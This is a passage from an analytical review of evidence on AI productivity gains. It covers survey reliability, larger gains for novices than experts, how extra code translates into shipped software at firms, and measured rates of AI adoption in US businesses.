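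METR used the three value questions to check whether people gave consistent answers. Someone who says they would have needed two months without AI to match one month's work should also say they would have produced half the value without it. The answers to these two questions differed noticeably, and correlations between the value measures were only moderate. METR removed ten of the original 359 responses for many inconsistencies or other signs of poor quality. These checks would not detect answers that were consistent but wrong.

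METR's own employees reported the lowest uplift in value of any group. They may have corrected their answers because they knew about the gap between perceived and measured speed, or they may have overcorrected. They may also do different work or find it harder to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that explanation is right, the other groups' answers are probably too high.

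The most extreme answers are another reason for doubt. Seven people reported an uplift of at least 10 on two or more of the value questions. METR found public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others and lacked the information to judge another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value.

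The sample was not representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and academics and PhD students made up 37% of the sample. It was still much larger than the samples in some surveys inside AI companies. METR (2026) reviewed a survey of Anthropic's staff from the company's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse.

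The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of a large gain in value. An AI model estimated the salaries, and some people offered more than their entire estimated pay. An employee's offer is also a poor measure of the gain from AI when most of that gain goes to the employer.

Respondents estimated their uplift in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. Developers in METR's first trial believed their uplift was about the same as the first figure at around that time, but their measured uplift in time was 0.84. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than time, but its respondents may have overestimated their uplift by as much.

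Respondents forecast a value uplift of 2.5 for March 2027. If uplift instead grew from 2 at the rate Kokotajlo assumes for engineers at AI laboratories, it would reach about 6.3 in a year. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether their reported uplift rises faster than they expected, but not whether their reports are accurate.

### Which measure each view is about

People on opposite sides of the debate can quote very different figures for the same work without contradicting each other. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimates that this corresponds to a researcher's work becoming roughly 2.3 to 2.9 times as valuable, assuming that coding took half of researchers' time before AI. The range falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 if AI makes code 1.83 times as long for the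 same function, which is a rough estimate from METR's first trial. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The calculation also assumes that AI speeds up only coding, so a sceptic could accept the eightfold increase and still say that half the job is no faster.

The fast-transformation view makes predictions about value, in the form of research progress. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, saving researchers time on their new tasks raises the progress multiplier only if those tasks matter to the research.

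Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how much can depend on this distinction. Anthropic had not made clear what its staff's fourfold uplift meant. It could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is an uplift on new tasks. It could also mean that AI helps the company as much as having everyone work four times as fast without it, which is an uplift in value. Redwood guessed that the uplift in value was about 1.55. If it were 4, the post's median forecast for an automated coder would shorten from four years to about 1.3.

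Kokotajlo's starting uplift of 2 draws on evidence that may mix these measures. METR thinks the tasks in its trials probably lay between old and new tasks, and suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys were thinking of new ones. Some of the gap between METR's 1.2 and the survey's 4 may therefore come from measuring different things, and a forecaster who attributed the whole gap to error in the trial would overcorrect.

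The slow-diffusion view also concerns value, mainly the value that reaches customers and the wider economy. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, compare software development to a sandwich whose layers are deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. They accept that AI compresses the middle layer, but argue that better capabilities alone will not compress the other two. This argument is compatible with a tenfold uplift on new coding tasks, but it would be much harder to reconcile with a similar uplift in value across the whole job.

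In Kwa's formula, their argument implies a low elasticity between coding and the rest of the job. If coding took half an engineer's time before AI and the elasticity is 0.25, even instant coding would raise value only about 2.5-fold. A field experiment would be evidence against such a low elasticity if it found a fourfold increase in value while people still did all the deciding and delivering.

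## Larger gains for novices than for experts

An average uplift can hide large differences between workers. In most of the early studies, AI helped weak or inexperienced workers more than strong ones. Less experienced programmers gained more in the company trials of Copilot, for example, while the experts in METR's study slowed down. This narrowing of the gap between weak and strong workers is known as skill compression. It may mean that AI spreads the know-how of good workers but cannot go beyond it. But the same pattern would appear if AI were overtaking workers from the bottom of the skill range upwards and had not yet reached the top.

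### Customer support, writing and consulting

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small American businesses' technical questions by chat. Their company introduced an assistant based on GPT-3, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

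Managers chose who received the tool first, and a shortage of trainers meant that colleagues on the same team received it at different times. Because access was staggered but not randomised, the researchers used difference-in-differences. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour. The weakest fifth, ranked by their earlier speed, success and customer ratings, resolved 36% more. The strongest fifth did not clearly speed up, and their success rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not have it.

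For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals two short writing tasks in early 2023, such as a press release or a delicate email, and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT for the second. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40%, an uplift of about 1.67, and raised quality by 18%. Everyone saved roughly ten minutes, but quality improved mostly for people whose first piece had received a low grade. A person's first grade was therefore a much poorer predictor of the second with ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.14 compared with 0.41 without it.

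The evidence from management consultants is weaker than it first appears. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them did 18 small tasks for launching a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the tasks, worked about 25% faster and received grades about 32% higher. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) adds that consultants in the lower half of the skill range improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%.

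But those two figures compare consultants' scores with AI to their own scores on an earlier task, not to a control group's. Some people in the lower half had probably done worse than usual on the first task and would have improved anyway. The overall spread of grades did not shrink either, with a standard deviation of 0.45 without AI and between 0.52 and 0.61 with it. AI may have replaced old differences between consultants with new ones, such as in how well they used it. Noy and Zhang avoided the first problem by comparing people with and without ChatGPT who had received the same grade on their first task.

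### When AI misled the consultants

The remaining 373 consultants received a case that Dell'Acqua and colleagues had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They had to decide which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The correct answer depended on details in the interview notes, although a spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
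|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to writing prompts | 60% | 26 minutes |

Graders who did not know the right answer found the recommendations written with AI more coherent, even when they were wrong. The introduction to prompts seems to have made matters worse, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

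The result shows that highly trained people can fail to notice when a tool is worse at a task than they are. The researchers chose a case on which GPT-4 would fail, so the result can't be used to estimate how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the limit of AI's abilities a "jagged frontier" because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on either side of it. Today's models may well solve this case, but they will fail on others.

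The best support agents had a similar problem. They followed more of the tool's suggestions over time, even though the quality of their chats had declined. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, also found that an AI assistant disrupted the work of the best agents. The assistant improved conversations with customers but did not increase how often their problems were resolved.

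### Two ways to close a gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool they studied passed the habits of strong workers to weak ones. Its developers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to chats by top performers, who tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution. Novices could learn from this, while experts mostly saw methods they already used.

Several findings fit this explanation. The similarity between weak and strong agents' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weak agents' writing changed more. The tool saved the most time on moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom seen but which appeared in the training data often enough for the tool to learn from them. During outages, when the tool gave no suggestions, agents who had usually followed its advice still handled chats faster than before they had the tool. This suggests they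 had learned something, but outages were rare and the estimates are noisy.

Noy and Zhang saw little sign of learning. A third of the ChatGPT group said they submitted its first answer unchanged, and most of the others edited only briefly. The group's work scored no higher on average than ChatGPT's unedited output. If everyone hands in ChatGPT's work, the gaps between writers will shrink.

A newer experiment separated learning from delegation by later taking the AI away. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution. Without AI, people with more education scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than people with less. With an assistant based on GPT-4.1, the gap fell by about three quarters, to 0.14.

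Everyone then answered questions about the task without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant did 0.17 standard deviations better than those who had not, but they still trailed more educated users by 0.20. People who relied heavily on AI did well on the main task even if they made little effort, but they did much better on the follow-up questions only if they had worked at the problem themselves. Most of the narrowing of the gap between the two education groups therefore seems to depend on having the assistant.

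### What happens as the model improves

A simple model shows why gains shrink as workers' skill approaches the AI's. Suppose three workers score 40, 60 and 80 on a task, and each hands in the better of their own work and the AI's.

| AI's level | Weak worker | Average worker | Expert | Gap between weak worker and expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 30 |
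| 70 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

If AI stays at 70, experts keep a smaller lead. If it reaches 90, experts gain for the first time, but workers add nothing to the quality of the result, so their employer has a reason to let the AI do the task alone. When gains reach more skilled workers, that may therefore be the last stage before AI replaces them.

A tool that only copies the best workers would tend not to get much better than they are. That describes the support assistant better than it describes current models, which usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding tasks. But the relevant measure is how well AI does the whole task, including any parts that need context it lacks, and by that measure the best models still fell short in Epoch's tests.

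The model also assumes that workers can tell which answer is better. The consultants could not, which is one reason strong workers can do worse when they use AI that is less capable than they are.

### When strong workers gain more

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 business owners in Kenya and gave a random group of them an AI adviser based on GPT-4. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser had no clear effect on average revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

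Strong and weak performers seemed to ask similar questions and receive similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed. The support agents had a much easier choice, since they knew what the customer was asking and could soon see how the customer reacted. A shopkeeper may need months to find out that a suggestion was bad.

Other studies have also found larger gains for stronger users. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers, in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones, and a study of a university debating competition, in which the better debaters benefited more. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) offers the theoretical explanation that more skilled people are better at checking AI's output, so they know where to direct their effort. Over time they may become still more skilled, while others stop trying.

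Which group gains more can change as AI improves. In a hypothetical example, two workers write and check reports. The weaker one needs six hours to draft a report and two to check it, and the stronger one needs half as long for each.

| What AI can do | Weaker worker's time | Stronger worker's time | Stronger worker's advantage in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 + 2 = 8 hours | 3 + 1 = 4 hours | 2 times |
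| Help anyone draft in 3 hours | 3 + 2 = 5 hours | 3 + 1 = 4 hours | 1.25 times |
| Draft instantly | 0 + 2 = 2 hours | 0 + 1 = 1 hour | 2 times |

The first AI tool helps only the weaker worker. The second leaves both workers with only the checking, which makes each four times as fast as they were without AI and restores the original gap between them. If a third tool could also do the checking, neither worker would be needed.

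Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, reach a similar conclusion with a general model. In many cases they study, better technology first reduces inequality and then increases it. The result depends on how AI's skill compares with the workers' and on whether people who are good at one part of a job also tend to be good at the others. A trial that finds a narrower gap between workers with one AI model is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the next AI model.

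### Who gains from agents

Coding agents might favour experts, because the person's job becomes specifying the work and judging the result, but there is little evidence on this. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) noted in January a lack of evidence on how developers with different levels of experience work with agents. In May, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) pointed out that the best-known productivity studies, including those that found larger gains for novices, had all tested autocomplete tools or chatbots.

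*Vibe Coding* concludes that gains are concentrated among inexperienced developers and on new projects. That fits METR's first trial, but the ten developers who returned for its second trial appeared to save time. Agents may therefore already be helping experts whom the earlier tools did not help.

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. The developers valued agents for speed but checked quality closely, and one complained of messy and needlessly long code. These are self-reports, so they do not show how much time the developers saved after subtracting the time spent checking.

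Adoption data cannot fill the gap. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) examined agent configurations on GitHub and found that people in better-paid occupations tend to adopt agents more, but adoption was more closely related to whether current tools can handle an occupation's tasks than to pay or education. People may adopt agents because they gain a lot from them, because their employers pay for the tools, or because their work is easy to hand over.

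### From performance gaps to pay gaps

If skill compression carries over to pay, pay gaps should shrink in jobs that AI affects. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) tested this with US earnings data from 2018 to June 2026. It compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the quarter least exposed, before and after ChatGPT's release.

The pay advantage from schooling fell by about 7% in the exposed occupations, relative to the others. For someone with four more years of schooling than a colleague, that would reduce the advantage from about 35% to 32%. This matches the direction of the Argentine experiment, where AI closed three quarters of the performance gap on one task, but the change in pay has so far been far smaller. The two figures measure different things, so their ratio does not show how much of the narrowing in performance carries over to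 pay.

The results for experience fit less well. Early in a career, the extra pay that comes with another year of experience grew by about a quarter of a percentage point. Late in a career, it shrank by about half that amount. If AI only helped novices catch up, as it did in customer support, early experience should have come to matter less for pay. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that AI makes textbook knowledge easy to get, which raises the value of judgement learned through practice, and that some older workers' experience goes out of date.

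Their method measures differences between occupations, not the effect of AI on any particular worker. The fall in the return to schooling began in the first year after ChatGPT's release, when many workplaces had barely started to use it. Another change at about the same time could be part of the cause, although leaving out the technology sector made little difference to the results.

Pay also might not rise with performance. Managers in the customer-support study warned that companies often raise targets when too many agents meet them, so a novice who resolves a third more issues may not earn more for long. Lichtinger argues in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that these experiments leave out several ways AI could affect inequality. They usually give everyone the same task, but employers can change the tasks, hire different people or replace workers with AI.

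Even a clear narrowing of pay gaps would not show whether change is fast or slow. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) built a model of the whole labour market in which AI narrows wage inequality under both slow and rapid progress. In the model, inequality falls mainly because AI makes tasks simpler, so more people can do them.

### Following the gains across model generations

A single trial in which AI narrows the gap between novices and experts fits both views about equally well. On the slow-diffusion view, AI spreads good practice while experts continue to supply judgement and context. On the fast-transformation view, AI's ability at the time of the trial was between that of novices and experts, and is still rising. To tell these views apart, researchers need to give similar workers the same tasks with successive models and record whether gains for the strongest workers grow and whether people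 with AI still do better than AI alone.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, comes closest to this design. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks averaging about 26 minutes, either without AI or with one of 13 models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time by about 8%. The estimate is imprecise, and a rough calculation from its p-value gives a range from almost nothing to 15%. Merali also counted people without AI as month zero, so part of the trend may come from having any model at all rather than a better one.

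At that rate, an uplift in time of 1.8 would become about 2 after a year. At the rate Kokotajlo assumes for engineers at AI laboratories, it would pass 5. This clear difference favours the slow-diffusion view for short office tasks. But Kokotajlo's forecast is about agents, while Merali's participants used a text chatbot with few tools, and reading and typing limit how fast anyone can work that way.

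The results for quality are more ambiguous. The output of models working alone improved steadily with the computing power used to train them, but when people used the same models, the quality of the final work stayed flat. Merali thinks people stopped once the work seemed good enough. But they earned a bonus for grades of 5 or more out of 7, and the average with AI was only 3.9, so most still had a reason to do better. A supporter of the slow-diffusion view could say that people limited the quality and will take time to learn to use better models. A supporter of the fast-transformation view could reply that employers will solve this by taking people out of the task.

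An earlier experiment with translators, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), suggested that larger models might help the least skilled most. If so, the largest gains had not yet shifted to more skilled workers, but the tasks were short and tested only one skill. Splitting the results of a trial like Merali's by the workers' earlier grades would show whether the gains have shifted since.

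The choice of tasks would matter as much as the choice of models. In early 2023, people already added nothing measurable to ChatGPT's work on Noy and Zhang's short writing tasks. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who were not using ChatGPT in their jobs said it was not useful there, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. A series of trials with tasks that did not require such information could show AI overtaking every expert while employers still needed those experts.

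## From code written to software shipped

When programmers work faster, their employer gains only if the extra code becomes software that people use. Programmers save their code in commits and bundle these into pull requests, which colleagues review and merge into the main version of the program. The team later packages the merged work as a release, a numbered version that users can install. AI tools sped up the writing first, and economists have measured how much of that gain remains at the later stages.

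### Gains that shrink towards release

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared three generations of tools. The first was the autocomplete version of Copilot from 2022. The second was interactive agents, such as Claude Code, which edit files while the developer supervises. The third was autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and submit a pull request. Many developers left public traces when they started using an agent, such as a file of instructions for Claude Code, and Microsoft supplied confidential records of Copilot use.

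The table gives the estimated gains 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted each tool.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
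| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | about 30% |

The totals add up separate estimates for different people, since the autocomplete users started using their tool in 2022 and the agent users started in 2025. Nobody observed a developer whose commits rose by 180% as they moved from one tool to the next. The total for releases includes no separate gain from autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves.

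The researchers also averaged each developer's percentage gain, so occasional contributors count as much as the busiest programmers. If one developer goes from two commits a week to four and another goes from 50 to 55, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 13%. The difference matters because interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter.

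Agents tend to write long-winded code, which inflates the first row and explains part of the steep drop after it. Release counts, by contrast, can understate output, because a team that publishes a new version every month will still publish 12 a year if each one contains three times as many features. Some of the gap between commits and releases may therefore come from fixed schedules rather than any bottleneck.

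### Whether the adopters were just busier

Developers may try a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so their output might have risen anyway. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active, and had opened a pull request, on the same date one year earlier. They didn't match within the same year because many developers use AI without leaving a public trace. The two groups' output followed the same path in the weeks before adoption.

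They then applied the same method to two products without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages a program with everything it needs to run). Both groups of adopters became much more active for a few weeks. The researchers judged that GitHub Pro had no lasting effect, while Docker users settled at 23% more commits. Docker itself may make people more productive, so they treat 23% as the most that adopting a tool during a busy period could add to their estimates. Most of the 109% rise in commits from interactive agents would remain after allowing for this. The 20% rise in releases is less certain, although the two products also had much smaller effects on releases than AI did.

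The autocomplete results are also consistent with the randomised company trials of Copilot. Demirer and colleagues estimate an 11% rise in pull requests, which is below the trials' estimate of 26% but within its interval of 6% to 46%.

The study is also limited to public projects, while companies keep most of their code private. Internal GitHub data from November 2025 showed that only 24% of the people who used autonomous agents could be identified from public traces. Results also varied by tool. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the estimates for Copilot's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. The researchers could not tell whether Claude Code was better or had attracted more skilled developers.

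### More apps, but no more use

If AI helps people finish more software, new apps should appear in app stores at a faster rate, and they have. Demirer and colleagues found that new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google Play, the number of new apps had been declining for years but recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

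Total use of new apps did not rise. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling in all three stores with usable data. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

They go a little too far in concluding from this that the extra apps did not even help by offering people something closer to their tastes. The share of iPhone apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, so if the number of new apps grew by more than half over the same period, more apps reached ten ratings than before.

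The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time and attention to give them. Demirer and colleagues cannot separate these explanations. The second would be a bottleneck outside software production, so faster code review would not remove it. App stores also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit might appear.

### Finished work inside companies

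Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured output inside companies using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. The August version of the paper covers about 700,000 workers at 718 firms. These firms list their programming tasks in an issue tracker and close each issue once the code is in use, so closed issues measure finished work better than pull requests do.

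The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences to compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. They argue that the timing depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and small pilots took, although a fast-growing firm might have hurried these steps.

Coding assistants had small effects, but coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These gains are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because they are averages across everyone at a firm, including people who never used the tools.

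The number of closed issues rose only slightly after firms adopted agents, and the rise could be due to chance. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%, so at most about two fifths of the gain in code reached finished work. AI might have led firms to take on larger issues, which would hide real growth. To check this, the researchers trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found that the average predicted time did not change.

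The extra code seems to have piled up in review. After firms adopted agents, reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, an article on the French programming site Developpez, reports that review time rose 49% and requests for revisions nearly doubled.

Chen and Stratton found no clear effect on employment after firms adopted agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in its engineers, so firms could still have cut one engineer in eight.

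### The estimate has moved

These results have changed as new data arrived. In January, Jellyfish summarised a preliminary version of the paper that covered about 500 companies and found no significant increase in features shipped. Chen and Stratton updated the paper again in November, and Woodruff (2026) reports the new figures in the blog post *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

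| Measure, after firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data run until | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | 30% more | 44% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more | 36% more |
| Closed issues | No clear rise, at most 12% | 14% more, borderline significance |

The November estimate for closed issues is above the maximum that the August data allowed. The data now run five months longer, so better models could explain the increase, but the set of firms also changed. The gain in finished work is now about 31% of the gain in code (13.7 / 44).

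In the November version, the time between submitting a pull request and getting approval rose by 56%. Firms responded by moving people from coding to review, and Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 23% while review labour rose by 43%. Bug reports per developer did not clearly change, so the additional reviewing probably caught many of the problems in the extra code. Woodruff cautions that the paper has no data on outages, and that companies that pay to monitor their engineering may be more disciplined than most.

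Other evidence on review is mixed. Awan (2026) studied 669 developers in 103 repositories and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. Reviews changed the same way in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes the change to a wider trend. Reviewers in open projects may have less reason to be strict than reviewers at a company whose customers would notice a failure.

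There also seems to be a bottleneck in automated testing. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites data from CircleCI, a company that builds and tests code for thousands of teams. Test runs rose by 59%, but the median team's runs on the main version of its program fell by 7%. The data include no control group, so we can't tell whether AI caused these changes.

### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

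In early 2026 Microsoft offered its engineers Claude Code and Copilot CLI, two agents that programmers operate by typing into a text window. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate a 24% rise in merged pull requests, which are code changes that reviewers have already accepted.

The researchers took engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January and predicted how many pull requests they would have merged without it, based on the output of colleagues who never used one. The estimated gain was 24%, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. By contrast, an earlier study of the Cursor editor in open-source projects found a gain that disappeared by the third month.

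As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the calculation as if the rollout had happened in October 2025. They found a change of −1%, so the adopters were not already pulling ahead of their colleagues. The adopters' products may still have become busier in January for other reasons. The researchers also work for a company that sells one of the two agents.

Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they did not use one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. The researchers do not treat this pattern as causal, because engineers may have turned to agents in weeks when their work was better suited to agents.

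Whether engineers tried Copilot CLI depended most on the people around them. Their odds of trying it were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager had recently used it. Use spread quickly this way, within months, but the company paid for the agents. It is unknown how many of the extra pull requests led to new features for customers.

### Why more code adds so little

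Economists often describe a bottleneck with a formula for combining two inputs:

Y = [a × A^ρ + (1 − a) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is finished output, A is the work that AI makes plentiful, such as code, and H is the human work it requires, such as review. The share a is the weight on A, and the elasticity of substitution between A and H is 1/(1 − ρ). Demirer and colleagues estimate this elasticity at 0.25, so ρ is −3 and extra code is a poor substitute for missing review.

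Suppose that a is one half and that A, H and Y all start at 1. If AI doubles the amount of code and people do no more reviewing than before,

Y = [0.5 × 2^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21

Output rises by 21%. If AI multiplies the code by ten, output rises by 26%, and any further increase in code would add less than one percentage point. The next table shows how the result depends on the elasticity.

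| Elasticity | Code doubles | Code rises tenfold | Unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 155% | 700% |
| 1 | 41% | 216% | No limit |

The elasticity matters only modestly when code doubles but a great deal when it rises tenfold. Early tools had small effects, so studies of them were a poor way to find out how strong the bottleneck would be later.

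The 26% limit also depends on H staying fixed. If programmers had spent half their time coding and could move all of it to the human work, H would double and the limit would become 2 × 1.26, the roughly 2.5-fold gain that Kwa's formula also gives. Reorganising work can therefore matter more than any further improvement in code generation, and the shift from coding to review in Chen and Stratton's data suggests that firms have begun to reorganise.

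The estimate of 0.25 is less certain than the calculations based on it. Demirer and colleagues fitted the formula to the autocomplete results alone. They applied it at each of the five steps from lines of code to releases, using a share of 0.75 instead of one half. They chose two numbers to match five measurements, and they describe the result as suggestive.

With these values in the fitted formula, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Interactive agents raised them by 20%, so if the formula is roughly right, agents must also have helped with stages after the code was written.

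### Whether review remains a bottleneck

The results so far fit the slow-diffusion view well. Firms got much more code but only a little more finished software, because people still had to check the code. According to Woodruff, 79% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's November data had adopted AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing. In 83% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. A firm cannot quickly hire people with that knowledge, so Woodruff doubts that extra staff would remove the review bottleneck.

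Someone who holds the fast-transformation view would reply that agents will take over review as they took over coding. The economists who measured the bottleneck partly agree, saying in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* that AI should be able to address the bottlenecks as it improves.

The GitHub data partly support this. The increase in pull requests was about 31% of the increase in commits with autocomplete (11 / 36) and 60% with interactive agents (65 / 109). Releases rose about as much as pull requests with autocomplete, but only 31% as much with interactive agents (20 / 65). This suggests that more of the increase in commits now leads to pull requests, but less of the increase in pull requests leads to releases. This finding is tentative because the ratios for autocomplete are imprecise and the release figures cover only people who had recently published a release.

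Weak pass-through in 2025 and early 2026 changes the odds between the two views only slightly, since both allowed for it. Chen and Stratton's November simulation of the next five years shows how much depends on the speed of review. In the simulation, software output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current speed, but rises by 341% if review speeds up as much as coding does.

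Each new generation of agents will make it easier to tell which path firms are on, if researchers use the same method at the same firms. The most useful measure is the share of the gain in code that reaches finished work, now about 31%. If agents double or triple the amount of code again and this share stays the same or falls, the slow-diffusion view will have passed a serious test. If the share climbs towards 100% because agents do the reviewing, the fast-transformation view will have been right about the main obstacle in software.

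The timing of any rise in finished work would help to explain it. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits declined and levelled off under two versions of Anthropic's Opus model, then jumped when Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. A similar jump in finished work, at many firms at once and soon after a new model appeared, would be hard to attribute to slow changes in organisation. If finished work rose at each firm only after the firm had redesigned its review process, that would fit the slow-diffusion view even if the eventual gain were large.

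Researchers would also need data on outages and other failures, because a firm can shorten its reviews by approving code that nobody has read. For the first few months, its figures would look the same as if AI had become good at reviewing code.

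## How many workers and firms use AI, and how much

The firms in Chen and Stratton's data pay to monitor their programmers, so they are not typical employers. AI's effect on the whole economy depends on how many other firms and workers use it, and for how much of their work. Published figures for AI use in the United States range from about 5% to 78%, mostly because researchers ask different people different questions.

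### Asking firms

The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2023 it began asking whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes at first and about 10% did by late 2025. The wording excluded simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026).

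In November 2025 the bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the rate jumped to 17.3%. The new wording caused that jump, but the rise since then is real growth. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026.

The U.S. Census Bureau then changed the wording again, asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" with a note that this used to be called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, traces the change to an executive order. The first two surveys with the new term gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change had little visible effect.

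Executives report much more use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, and found that 69% of firms use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, cites 78% from a November 2025 survey of American executives. That figure weights firms by number of employees, so it estimates the share of workers whose firms use AI.

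Weighting firms by number of employees can greatly change the measured rate of AI use, because firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of the workers. Suppose 99 firms have ten employees each and one has 1,000. If 18 of the small firms and the large one use AI, then only 19% of the firms use it, but those firms employ 59% of the workers.

Weighting by employment explains only part of the gap between the Census Bureau's adoption figure and the executives'. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyses extra AI questions that the bureau asked from November 2025 to January 2026. It puts adoption at 18% of firms, or 32% after weighting, which closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points. Allen suggests that executives may know more about their firms, or may feel pressure to report using AI. People who answer the Census survey may also think it refers to substantial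 use, and about a tenth of them say they do not know.

Payment records are a useful check on surveys because they do not depend on how respondents interpret a question. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of the businesses in an index by Ramp, a corporate card company, paid for an AI product or service in September. But the index covers only Ramp's customers, who may not be typical. It also misses free tools and AI features inside other software, and it does not measure how much firms use what they bought.

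### Asking workers

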